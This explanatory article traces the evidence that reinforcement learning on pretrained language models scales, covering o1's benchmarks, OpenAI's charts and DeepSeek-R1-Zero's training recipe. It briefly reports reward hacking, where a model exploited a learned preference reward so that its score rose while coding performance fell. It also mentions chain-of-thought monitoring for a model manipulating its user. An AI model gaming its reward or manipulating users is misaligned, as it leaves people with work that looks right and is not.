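# o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero: the evidence that reinforcement learning on pretrained models scales

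## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and what it means to scale

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network on a vast quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. Later stages prepare it for use, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and an algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded attempts more likely.

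OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy improved consistently with more reinforcement learning (RL) and with more time spent thinking before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this model learned to produce long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct answers, with no worked solutions to imitate. These two models are the main source of the claim that RL on pretrained models "scales", meaning roughly that more computation keeps producing better results. The word covers several claims, and distinguishing them requires defining some terms.

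### One problem, three kinds of training

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. At the time, even the largest language models did poorly on them. In a typical problem, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, and the task is to work out how much she earns a day. She has 9 eggs left to sell, so the answer is $18.

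In pretraining, the egg problem is just text. If a web page contains the problem and a solution, the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, including the "18" that follows "9 × 2 =". If the page gets the arithmetic wrong, the network learns to predict the wrong answer. A model with only this training is called a base model. It may have learned a lot of mathematics, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. It might follow the egg problem with a solution or with another exercise, since textbooks contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

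Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples. The training item is now the question together with a good solution, such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left; 9 × 2 = 18", and the algorithm raises the probability of every token in that solution. A person or another model has to write the solution first. When another model writes it, the procedure is called distillation.

RL needs only the question and a way to score the model's answer. Suppose the model makes four attempts, or rollouts. In the first, it subtracts correctly and reaches 18. In the second, it forgets the baking, multiplies 13 by 2 and gets 26. In the third, it counts the nine eggs and stops, answering 9. In the fourth, it adds the price to the number of eggs, 16 + 2, and also gets 18. If the reward is 1 for "18" and 0 for anything else, training makes the first and fourth attempts more likely and the other two less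 likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, and its chain of thought, the text it writes before the answer, can take any form and be any length as long as the final number is right.

### Where the reward comes from

The scoring rule in this example is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer passes a check. For mathematics, the check compares the answer with a known one, and for programming, it runs the code on test cases. The weakness of this rule is that nonsensical reasoning earns full marks if it reaches the right number, as in the attempt that computed 16 + 2.

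A process reward grades each step. It would mark "16 + 2" as wrong, and it would find the exact line where the attempt that reached 26 went wrong. The drawback is the amount of human labeling required. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions to train a model that could grade steps by itself.

By 2024, most chatbots had been trained with RL that used a learned model of human preference. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors, asked people to rank competing outputs, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then ran RL against its scores. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. So RL on a pretrained model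 was not new in 2024. But a preference model measures what people like, which for the egg problem includes tone and layout as well as arithmetic. It also makes errors that RL can exploit. DeepSeek gave this risk of exploitation as a reason for keeping learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes a run in which the score from a preference model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

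A rule that checks answers is much harder to exploit, but it restricts training to tasks whose answers a machine can check. Most of the evidence on scaling therefore comes from mathematics and code, and it may not apply to essay writing or legal advice.

### Three ways to count a success

Language models sample their output with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the average share of problems solved with a single attempt. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. A majority vote checks only the most common final answer among many attempts, and cons@64 is the version with 64 attempts.

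Estimating pass@k from a single batch of k attempts is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number of attempts, n, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n would include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. On the egg problem, four attempts give 18, three give 26, two give 9 and one gives 24. On a harder problem, one attempt is right and six give the same wrong answer.

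| | Egg problem | Harder problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts out of 10 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Pass@1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Majority vote over 10 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 98% | 50% | 74% |

One model thus scores 25%, 50% or 74%, depending on the measure. The vote succeeds on the egg problem with fewer than half the attempts correct, because the wrong answers are scattered. On the harder problem, the wrong attempts tend to give the same answer, so the vote fails. Pass@k gives the highest score of the three, but it assumes a checker that can pick out a correct attempt, which users seldom have.

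The gap between the measures can be large. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and needed only one to succeed. The gap also matters for interpreting RL. If training increased the number of successes in ten attempts at the harder problem from one to nine, pass@1 would rise from 10% to 90%, but pass@10 would stay at 100%.

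### The tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of three benchmarks that recur in the evidence, is a high-school competition that qualifies students for the US Mathematical Olympiad. Each exam has 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check and hard to guess. One problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so DeepSeek averaged the results of 64 attempts at each problem to get a stable pass@1.

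GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with four-way multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field got 65% of the full set of 448 questions right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Model developers usually report results on the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. Pass@k means little on GPQA because blind guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a 25% success rate per sample gives a pass@10 of about 94%.

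Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates its competitors, as chess federations do. Laboratories rate their models by having them attempt past problems under simulated contest rules, but the simulations differ. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem, while DeepSeek took problems from ten of the site's second-division contests and had experts write the test cases. Ratings from different laboratories are therefore only loosely comparable.

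The 2024 scores on all three benchmarks, such as o1's 74% on AIME, are still useful as evidence about a training method, though they don't show what current models can do. Benchmarks were already quickly becoming too easy at the time. OpenAI left GSM8K out of its comparison because leading models scored too well for the results to distinguish them, three years after Cobbe and colleagues had published it as a challenge.

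### What others had tried before September 2024

The idea of rewarding a model for its own correct solutions predates o1 and R1-Zero. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out reasoning for many questions, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated the cycle with the improved version. They showed that this loop approximates RL with an outcome reward, since discarding a failed attempt is like giving it zero reward. The model initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds it reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of numbers with up to five digits. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, so progress stops when the model can't solve any new problems. Zelikman and colleagues partly got around this by showing the model the correct answer and asking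 it to reason towards it.

In the same year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a method very close to R1-Zero's in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They put five worked examples in the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter base model and trained it for a few rounds on those of its own GSM8K solutions that ended in the correct number. With majority voting, the error rate fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, close to the 22.3% reached by imitating human solutions. But among problems with a correct final answer, human graders found a faulty step in 19.8% of the RL model's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the imitating model's. The graders disagreed often enough that the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction fits the worry about 16 + 2. The experiment ran for at most five rounds on grade-school problems, so it could not show whether the gains would continue.

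Work on process rewards seemed more promising for a while. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a model based on GPT-4 and used a step-grading model to select the best one. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of a sample of competition problems from the MATH dataset, a higher rate than with majority voting or a grader trained only on final answers. They deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with RL, so their result is evidence for using more computation at answering time but does not show what rewarding each step would do in training.

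DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm later used for R1-Zero. GRPO scores each rollout against others on the same question. The setup was more conventional than R1-Zero's. Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, scored its attempts with a learned reward model, and capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens. RL raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. In a comparison on a smaller model, rewarding steps worked better than rewarding whole solutions. They also found that RL improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k, and inferred that it had made correct answers more frequent without extending what the model could do.

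RL produced limited gains in this work. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reviews earlier attempts with process rewards, RL and search, and concludes that none had matched o1's general reasoning performance.

### Four claims in one word

In pretraining, "scaling" has a fairly strict meaning. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on code, the error in predicting the next token fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.13. Each tenfold increase in parameters reduced the error by about 26%, so a developer could measure small models and forecast the error of a large one. Benchmark scores cannot keep improving like this indefinitely, because they stop at 100%. In the same experiments, pass@1 followed an S-shaped curve as models grew, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off.

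Applied to RL on pretrained models, the word bundles together four claims:

1. Scores rise steadily with RL compute, the computation spent on reinforcement learning, including the sampling of rollouts.
2. Scores rise with thinking compute, the computation a trained model spends when it answers, mostly on the length and number of its chains of thought.
3. The effect recurs in other groups' hands and on other base models.
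4. The growth is predictable and continues at larger budgets.

OpenAI asserted the first two for o1, with a plot for each. Both plots put compute on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total compute by the same factor.

Gains from thinking compute do not require RL. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% by sampling 40 solutions and taking the most common answer, without any further training. If RL teaches a model to write longer chains of thought, then a score that rises during training reflects more thinking as well as better thinking. Separating the two effects takes an experiment that holds length fixed.

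Repeating the result with different base models matters because they differ in their pretraining data. A model pretrained on a lot of worked mathematics might improve with rewards that would do little for another model, so a single successful run is not enough to tell whether the improvement came from the algorithm or the base model.

Prediction is the most demanding of the four. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so a steady rise over the range that one laboratory tested could be followed by a plateau just beyond it. The STaR loop improved for many rounds before it levelled off. Ruling out such a plateau requires fitting a curve to small runs, recording the result it implies for a large run, and then doing the large run.

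## What OpenAI published about o1 and what others inferred

In September 2024, OpenAI published its case for o1, which consisted of test scores, two charts and a few paragraphs about training that lacked the detail anyone would need to repeat it. At the same time, it released an early version of the model, o1-preview, and a smaller one, o1-mini. Outsiders could test only those two until OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December.

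### The scores

On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with a single sample per problem and 83% by majority vote over 64 samples. It reached 93%, or 13.9 of 15 problems, when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. That score would place a student among the top 500 in the United States and above the cutoff for the national olympiad.

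An appendix to the announcement adds results for o1-preview and reports single attempts and majority votes separately. The last row shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
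| GPQA Diamond, cons@64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU, pass@1 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The 12% in the main text matches neither of GPT-4o's AIME scores in the appendix. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring method. In a talk OpenAI hosted in October 2024, the researcher Ahmed El-Kishky described a jump from about 13% to 83%, which are the majority-vote scores. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%.

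The gap is very large either way, and majority voting alone does not explain it. Taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers raised that model's score by only four points, which left it far below o1's score from a single attempt. The two models did not use equal amounts of computation, though. OpenAI ran o1 at its "maximal test-time compute setting" and did not publish how much computation that involved.

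It is also unclear how much of the gap RL explains, because OpenAI never said it built o1 from GPT-4o. Comparing o1-preview with o1 is more informative. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI says it produced o1 through further training with additional RL compute. Between the two versions, the AIME score rose by 30 points and the Codeforces rating by 415, but GPQA rose by only 4 points and MMLU fell slightly. The extra training therefore helped most on contest problems, whose answers are easy to check. However, OpenAI trained o1, but not o1-preview, to write and run code while working on a problem, which may explain part of the Codeforces gain.

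For GPQA Diamond, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions, and o1 was the first model to beat them. OpenAI cautioned that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects. In physics, o1's pass@1 was 92.8%, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o, but its lead in biology was much smaller, at 69.2% to 61.6%. When people compared open-ended answers, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

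o1-preview also outperformed GPT-4o on an early outside test that OpenAI had not chosen, but the results were more modest than those OpenAI published. ARC Prize runs a competition based on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to require adaptation to unfamiliar problems. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public puzzles and GPT-4o solved 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional chat model from Anthropic, solved 21% without o1-preview's long thinking. It averaged 0.3 minutes per puzzle, compared with 4.2 for o1-preview.

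### The programming olympiad

OpenAI also entered a model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. It trained o1-ioi by continuing RL from o1 with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The model competed under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile.

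Part of that score came from the way OpenAI chose the submissions, since fifty picked at random would have averaged 156 points. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the system sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask of a problem. The model also wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. It then ranked the groups using test results and a learned scoring function, with weights that OpenAI had tuned on problems from earlier years.

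When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points without any selection, just above the threshold for a gold medal. This is a coverage score, like pass@k, because the contest's judge picks out the successes. The model could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure couldn't reliably find them within 50 submissions.

The Codeforces results followed the same pattern. The extra RL on programming added 134 points, raising the rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Selection added another 407. Discarding every program that failed the problem's public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214. These figures are fairly safe from contamination, since OpenAI used contests held after its cutoff for pretraining and RL data and searched for test problems the model might have seen.

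OpenAI then tried its next model, o3, without the hand-built procedure. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers from an OpenAI chart that o3 had about ten times o1's training compute. o3 scored 395.64 points on the same olympiad problems with 50 submissions per problem. The researchers saw it write a slow but reliable solution and compare the outputs with those of its faster program, which is similar to what they had designed by hand for o1-ioi. They concluded that large-scale RL alone could replace such designs.

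That conclusion goes slightly too far. OpenAI still used a selection rule, although a very simple one. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most thinking compute. The o3 version in this test also had newer training data. OpenAI explained o3 as a further scaling up of RL, but *o3*, a forum post on the model's announcement, points out that it was not clear whether o3 had a new base model. RL is probably the main reason for the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

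### Two charts without units

The scaling claim rests on two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. One plot varies the compute used for RL training, and the other varies the compute the trained model uses for thinking. Accuracy rises steadily in both. OpenAI gave no units for the compute, and when it returned to the subject in February 2025, it reprinted the same two plots. A speaker at the October talk said that thinking longer helped on all reasoning tasks, but OpenAI showed no such chart for any benchmark other than AIME.

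The charts are good evidence that, for one training recipe and one exam, accuracy kept rising with compute throughout the range tested. This was new because earlier RL experiments on language models had produced limited gains.

On the logarithmic axis, the improvement appears to need less compute than it does. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. A model that scores 40% with one unit of compute then reaches 60% with ten units and 80% with a hundred. The first gain takes 9 more units and the second takes 90, but the two steps look the same on the chart. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, acknowledged the diminishing returns from longer thinking in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

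Without units, outsiders can't work out how much compute a percentage point of accuracy took or compare o1's run with another laboratory's. The training chart also appears to follow a single model, since its title refers to accuracy "during training". Such a curve can show that a run was still improving, but not what a larger run would achieve. OpenAI published no fitted curve or forecast like those developers use in pretraining. It also didn't show how long the chains of thought were at each point in training, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning.

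OpenAI did not explain how it varied the amount of thinking for the chart of thinking compute. The phrase "maximal test-time compute setting" suggests that it had a control that made the model think for longer. But Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a December 2024 newsletter article by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes how to draw the same chart without one, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. A chart made this way would show that longer answers tended to be right more often, but not that making the model write more improves its answers. At the October talk, an OpenAI colleague asked how much thinking a question should get, and the reply was that, for the time being, the model decided.

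You can't tell much about the method from a straight line on such a chart either. ARC Prize compared o1's line with an earlier result by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's worked examples. His score rose along the same kind of line as the number of programs grew, reaching 43%. GPT-4o had none of o1's training, and its gains came from trial and error with a reliable checker.

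ARC Prize also predicted that charts of accuracy against compute would become much more common, because a single score means little when the developer can choose how long a model thinks. OpenAI's researchers later argued for the same practice. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) says the right way to evaluate models is to plot their scores against compute or time. By his account, o1 thought for seconds and o3 for minutes, while systems built around 2026 models work for days or weeks.

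### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

Users of o1 saw a model-written summary of its chain of thought, but not the chain itself. OpenAI's main reason for hiding the chain was that developers might be able to monitor it for signs that a model was trying to manipulate its user. For this to work, they could not train the model to make its chain polite or compliant with company policy, and a chain without that training might contain things that OpenAI did not want to show users. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the chain had disadvantages, and to partly make up for them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the chain in its answer.

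The monitoring argument depends on OpenAI's stated assumption that the chain is a legible and faithful record of how the model reaches its answers. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the announcement's section on safety. There, OpenAI reported teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in context, but in the section on hiding the chain, it ruled out training policy compliance onto the chain. Both can be true if, for example, the training scored only the final answers, but OpenAI did not say so.

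OpenAI had at least as clear a commercial motive for hiding the chains. A rival with access to them could train its own model to imitate them, which is much easier than working out how to produce them with RL. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the decision was not contentious inside the company, and he compared it to keeping a model's weights private. According to Lambert's September 2024 Interconnects article, *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, OpenAI sent cease-and-desist emails to users who tried to extract the chains. It also charged the same rate for the hidden text as for the visible answer.

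For anyone trying to understand o1, this left eight complete examples that OpenAI had chosen for the announcement.

### Guesses from the outside

OpenAI's announcement described, in one sentence, a large-scale RL algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought in a "data-efficient" way. In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter inferred from this sentence that the reward came from problems with checkable answers, that the thinking took place in a single stream of text, and that the set of problems was limited. They then considered four methods that might fit.

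The egg problem from the previous section shows how these methods differ. "Guess and check" is the STaR approach of training on the attempts that reach the correct answer, 18. Process rewards could favour the correct subtraction even in an attempt that goes wrong later. A third possibility borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. A search algorithm explores several continuations at each step and follows the promising ones, and the developer trains the model on what the search finds. In "learning to correct", the developer adds a successful correction to a failed attempt, such as the one that left out the baking, and trains the model on the whole text to teach it to recover from mistakes.

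Rush and Ritter found a weakness in each of the four possible explanations of o1. Guess and check was simple and had worked before, but there was no evidence that it taught a model to plan or correct itself. It was unclear whether process rewards were enough for planning. AlphaZero-style search was complicated, took a lot of compute, and did not fit well with comments from OpenAI. Learning to correct explained the self-correction in the published examples, but few experiments supported it.

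Many early readers thought o1 also ran a search each time it answered a question. ARC Prize speculated that a second component judged the chain of thought as o1 wrote it, with search or backtracking over the text. In a September article in Interconnects, Lambert proposed more specifically that o1 wrote several candidates for each step, rated them itself and continued from the best, and that process rewards had taught it to rate them. He based this partly on the price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, four times the price of GPT-4o according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. Lambert doubted o1 was larger than GPT-4o, so he suspected it was doing extra work that users didn't see. He knew OpenAI had described o1 as a "model" and "not a system", but thought this description might be incomplete.

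By December he had changed his mind. In the later Interconnects article, he argued that o1 wrote one long chain with no branching, and that its training relied on rewards for correct final answers. In his view, the only search was the trial and error of RL. He had some evidence from his own work on Tülu 3, an open model. When his team trained it with outcome rewards for much longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. Nobody had designed this behaviour. But he suspected that OpenAI also used other language models to find where a failed chain had gone wrong and to suggest a better next step.

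The interview with Sequoia Capital supports the simpler picture. Hunter Lightman, first author on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, recalled a newly trained model scoring higher on mathematics than any specialised system OpenAI had built. In its chains of thought, he saw it stop, declare a step wrong and look for another way. Brown recalled long discussions about how to make a model backtrack like this. The team then tried letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared without anyone building it in. Brown contrasted o1 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which used a form of tree search that suited Go but failed in poker. Lightman and Brown were promoting their own product, but their recollections are specific and agree with what Lambert's team saw in Tülu 3.

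Some groups tried to rebuild o1. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, started from the eight published chains. They counted tokens and key words, and had two doctoral students in mathematics analyse the reasoning. Harder problems had longer chains, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked the places where the model changed direction. They guessed that o1's ability came from "journey learning", meaning training on the whole path to a solution, including wrong turns. To produce such paths, they ran a tree search guided by a process reward model and turned the result into continuous text.

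After SFT on 327 of these examples, their 7-billion-parameter models scored about 8 points higher on MATH problems than after conventional SFT on direct solutions. Qin and colleagues called this the most crucial part of o1 that they had decoded, but admitted that they lacked the evidence to confirm their explanation of how o1's long thoughts work. Because their experiment used SFT, it shows that imitating exploratory reasoning can help a small model, but not how o1 learned to reason that way.

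The group soon turned to distillation, which *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) recommends as a cheaper and more reliable way to get long chains. The researchers prompted o1-mini to expand the summaries of its hidden reasoning and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. Their model beat o1-preview on AIME, but *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes that o1-mini does too, so the result doesn't mean that the student overtook its teacher. It does show that hiding the chains gave OpenAI only limited protection, and that a model can acquire much of this ability without any RL of its own.

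### What became of the guesses

Later statements from OpenAI settled some of the disagreement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the company's reasoning models as "just" large language models that had learned through RL with well-defined goals. In the February 2025 paper, OpenAI likewise attributes o1's performance to RL on a long internal chain of thought and describes sampling and selection only as additions for programming contests.

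| | What OpenAI stated | What others inferred in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing about o1's; for o1-mini, pretraining gave extra weight to reasoning data | About the size of GPT-4o, or smaller | Unknown |
| Training data | The process was "data-efficient" | Mostly mathematics, code and other checkable problems | Partly confirmed; the amounts and sources are unknown |
| Reward | Well-defined goals | Correct final answers, perhaps with human or model judgments for vaguer tasks | Partly confirmed; the exact mixture is unknown |
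| Algorithm | Large-scale RL | A standard policy-gradient method, or repeated fine-tuning on successful attempts | Unknown |
| Process reward | Nothing | Central to the early guesses, less so by December | Unknown |
| Search at answer time | One model, not a system | Branching search over steps, then one long chain | OpenAI's accounts contradict branching search in ordinary use |

The last row needs a qualification, because OpenAI did use a learned scoring function to choose among samples, both for the 93% on AIME and at the olympiad. It may have used something similar during training. OpenAI has continued to keep the algorithm secret. In his 2026 lecture, Brown used DeepSeek's GRPO and R1-Zero to explain how this kind of training works.

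The table also doesn't show whether o1 went through SFT on written examples before RL. In an OpenAI video that Rush and Ritter quote, a researcher recalls the discovery that a model trained with RL on its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people. At the October talk, Giambattista Parascandolo, another member of the o1 team, gave a practical reason for preferring RL: people rarely write down their inner monologue, so there is little of it to imitate. Neither remark rules out an initial round of SFT, and Lambert thought it likely that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators for some written examples. The o1 results are therefore evidence that RL can greatly improve a language model's reasoning, but they can't show that it works on a base model that hasn't first been fine-tuned on worked solutions.

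DeepSeek published R1-Zero in January 2025. Its success without process rewards or tree search made the simplest account of o1 much more believable, although OpenAI may have used a different method. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, came close to confirming the connection. In a message that *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* reproduces, he congratulated DeepSeek on an "o1-level reasoning model" and acknowledged that it had independently found "some of the core ideas" behind OpenAI's own model, but he did not say which ones.

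## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained

OpenAI has kept o1's training method secret, but DeepSeek described R1-Zero's in detail. The fullest account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), gives the settings of the run. DeepSeek started with a base model and trained it for 10,400 steps. At each step, its system gave the model 32 questions, sampled 16 attempts at each, checked every final answer with a fixed rule, and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely.

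### The base model and the prompt

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. In this kind of model, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, so generating text takes far less computation than using all 671 billion would. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

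DeepSeek arrived at a model this large by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports in its supplement that DeepSeek first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

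The pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books and included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add text written by other models, but it found that some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate during RL, but its base model had already been trained on many.

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek placed each question inside a short template that made an answer the natural continuation. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons first and then answers, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. For the egg problem, the prompt would end with the question about the farmer's earnings and a label showing that the assistant speaks next.

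DeepSeek kept the template this bare to see which reasoning habits would develop during RL. The template has no instructions to check work, try another method or write at length. It does instruct the model to reason before answering, so the model did not have to discover chain-of-thought reasoning through RL.

### The questions and how a program checks them

*DeepSeek-R1* lists four sets of reasoning questions, about 80,000 in all.

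| Set | Questions | Expected answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Compare with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A program | Run it on test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Compare with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Compare with the correct answer |

The mathematics questions come from exams and competitions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. The code questions resemble those on Codeforces, and their hidden tests check a program's speed as well as its output. DeepSeek also describes bug-fixing tasks taken from real software projects. For each task, the model receives a description of the fault, the faulty code and tests that the repaired code must pass. The number of these tasks is unclear because DeepSeek's table includes bug fixing in the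 17,000 code questions, while the accompanying text lists 17,000 contest questions and another 8,000 bug-fixing problems.

Almost half of the science questions are about chemistry. Biology accounts for 31%, physics for 16%, and topics such as health for the rest. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to check, but a model can get them right by guessing. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question would include four correct ones on average, and training would then reinforce whatever text came before them.

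The logic set contains brain teasers from the web and puzzles that DeepSeek generated, such as ciphers and arithmetic games. It also includes problems built from programming questions and their test cases. The generated puzzles are convenient for RL because the program that creates a puzzle can also supply its answer.

Every question therefore needs a reliable answer or a set of tests, but not a worked solution. Building the tests can take a lot of work. DeepSeek collected over 7,000 contest problems for R1, but the official test cases were not public, so it had an older model write programs that generated test inputs. It then ran real submissions against the tests and discarded any test that a correct submission failed. From the remaining tests, it chose the ones that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions.

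DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The answer is the whole argument, so there is no final number to compare with a reference.

### Two rewards and no learned judge

Each attempt could earn an accuracy reward and a format reward. For a mathematics question, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The model had to write its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

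Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. A learned reward model could in principle assess it, but DeepSeek avoided one because R1-Zero might learn to exploit it. Retraining the reward model as R1-Zero changed would also have taken more compute and complicated the process. DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* had described a version of GRPO that kept updating the reward model on fresh samples, because an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the model it scores has changed.

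DeepSeek also tried two of the more elaborate methods that outsiders had proposed as explanations of o1. The first was a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct. Grading by another model gave unsatisfactory results, and grading by people was too slow to scale. The second method was a tree search modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Text can continue in far more ways than a game can, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and that model was hard to train. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not rule out either method as a way to produce a good reasoning model.

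The company saw a risk in asking a model to judge quality without a correct answer to compare against. But it later found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a known reference, and it listed this method alongside fixed rules as a robust check.

### From 16 rewards to 16 advantages

After scoring the attempts, GRPO compares them with one another. It calculates an advantage for each one, which determines whether the update makes that attempt more or less likely, and by how much:

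Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

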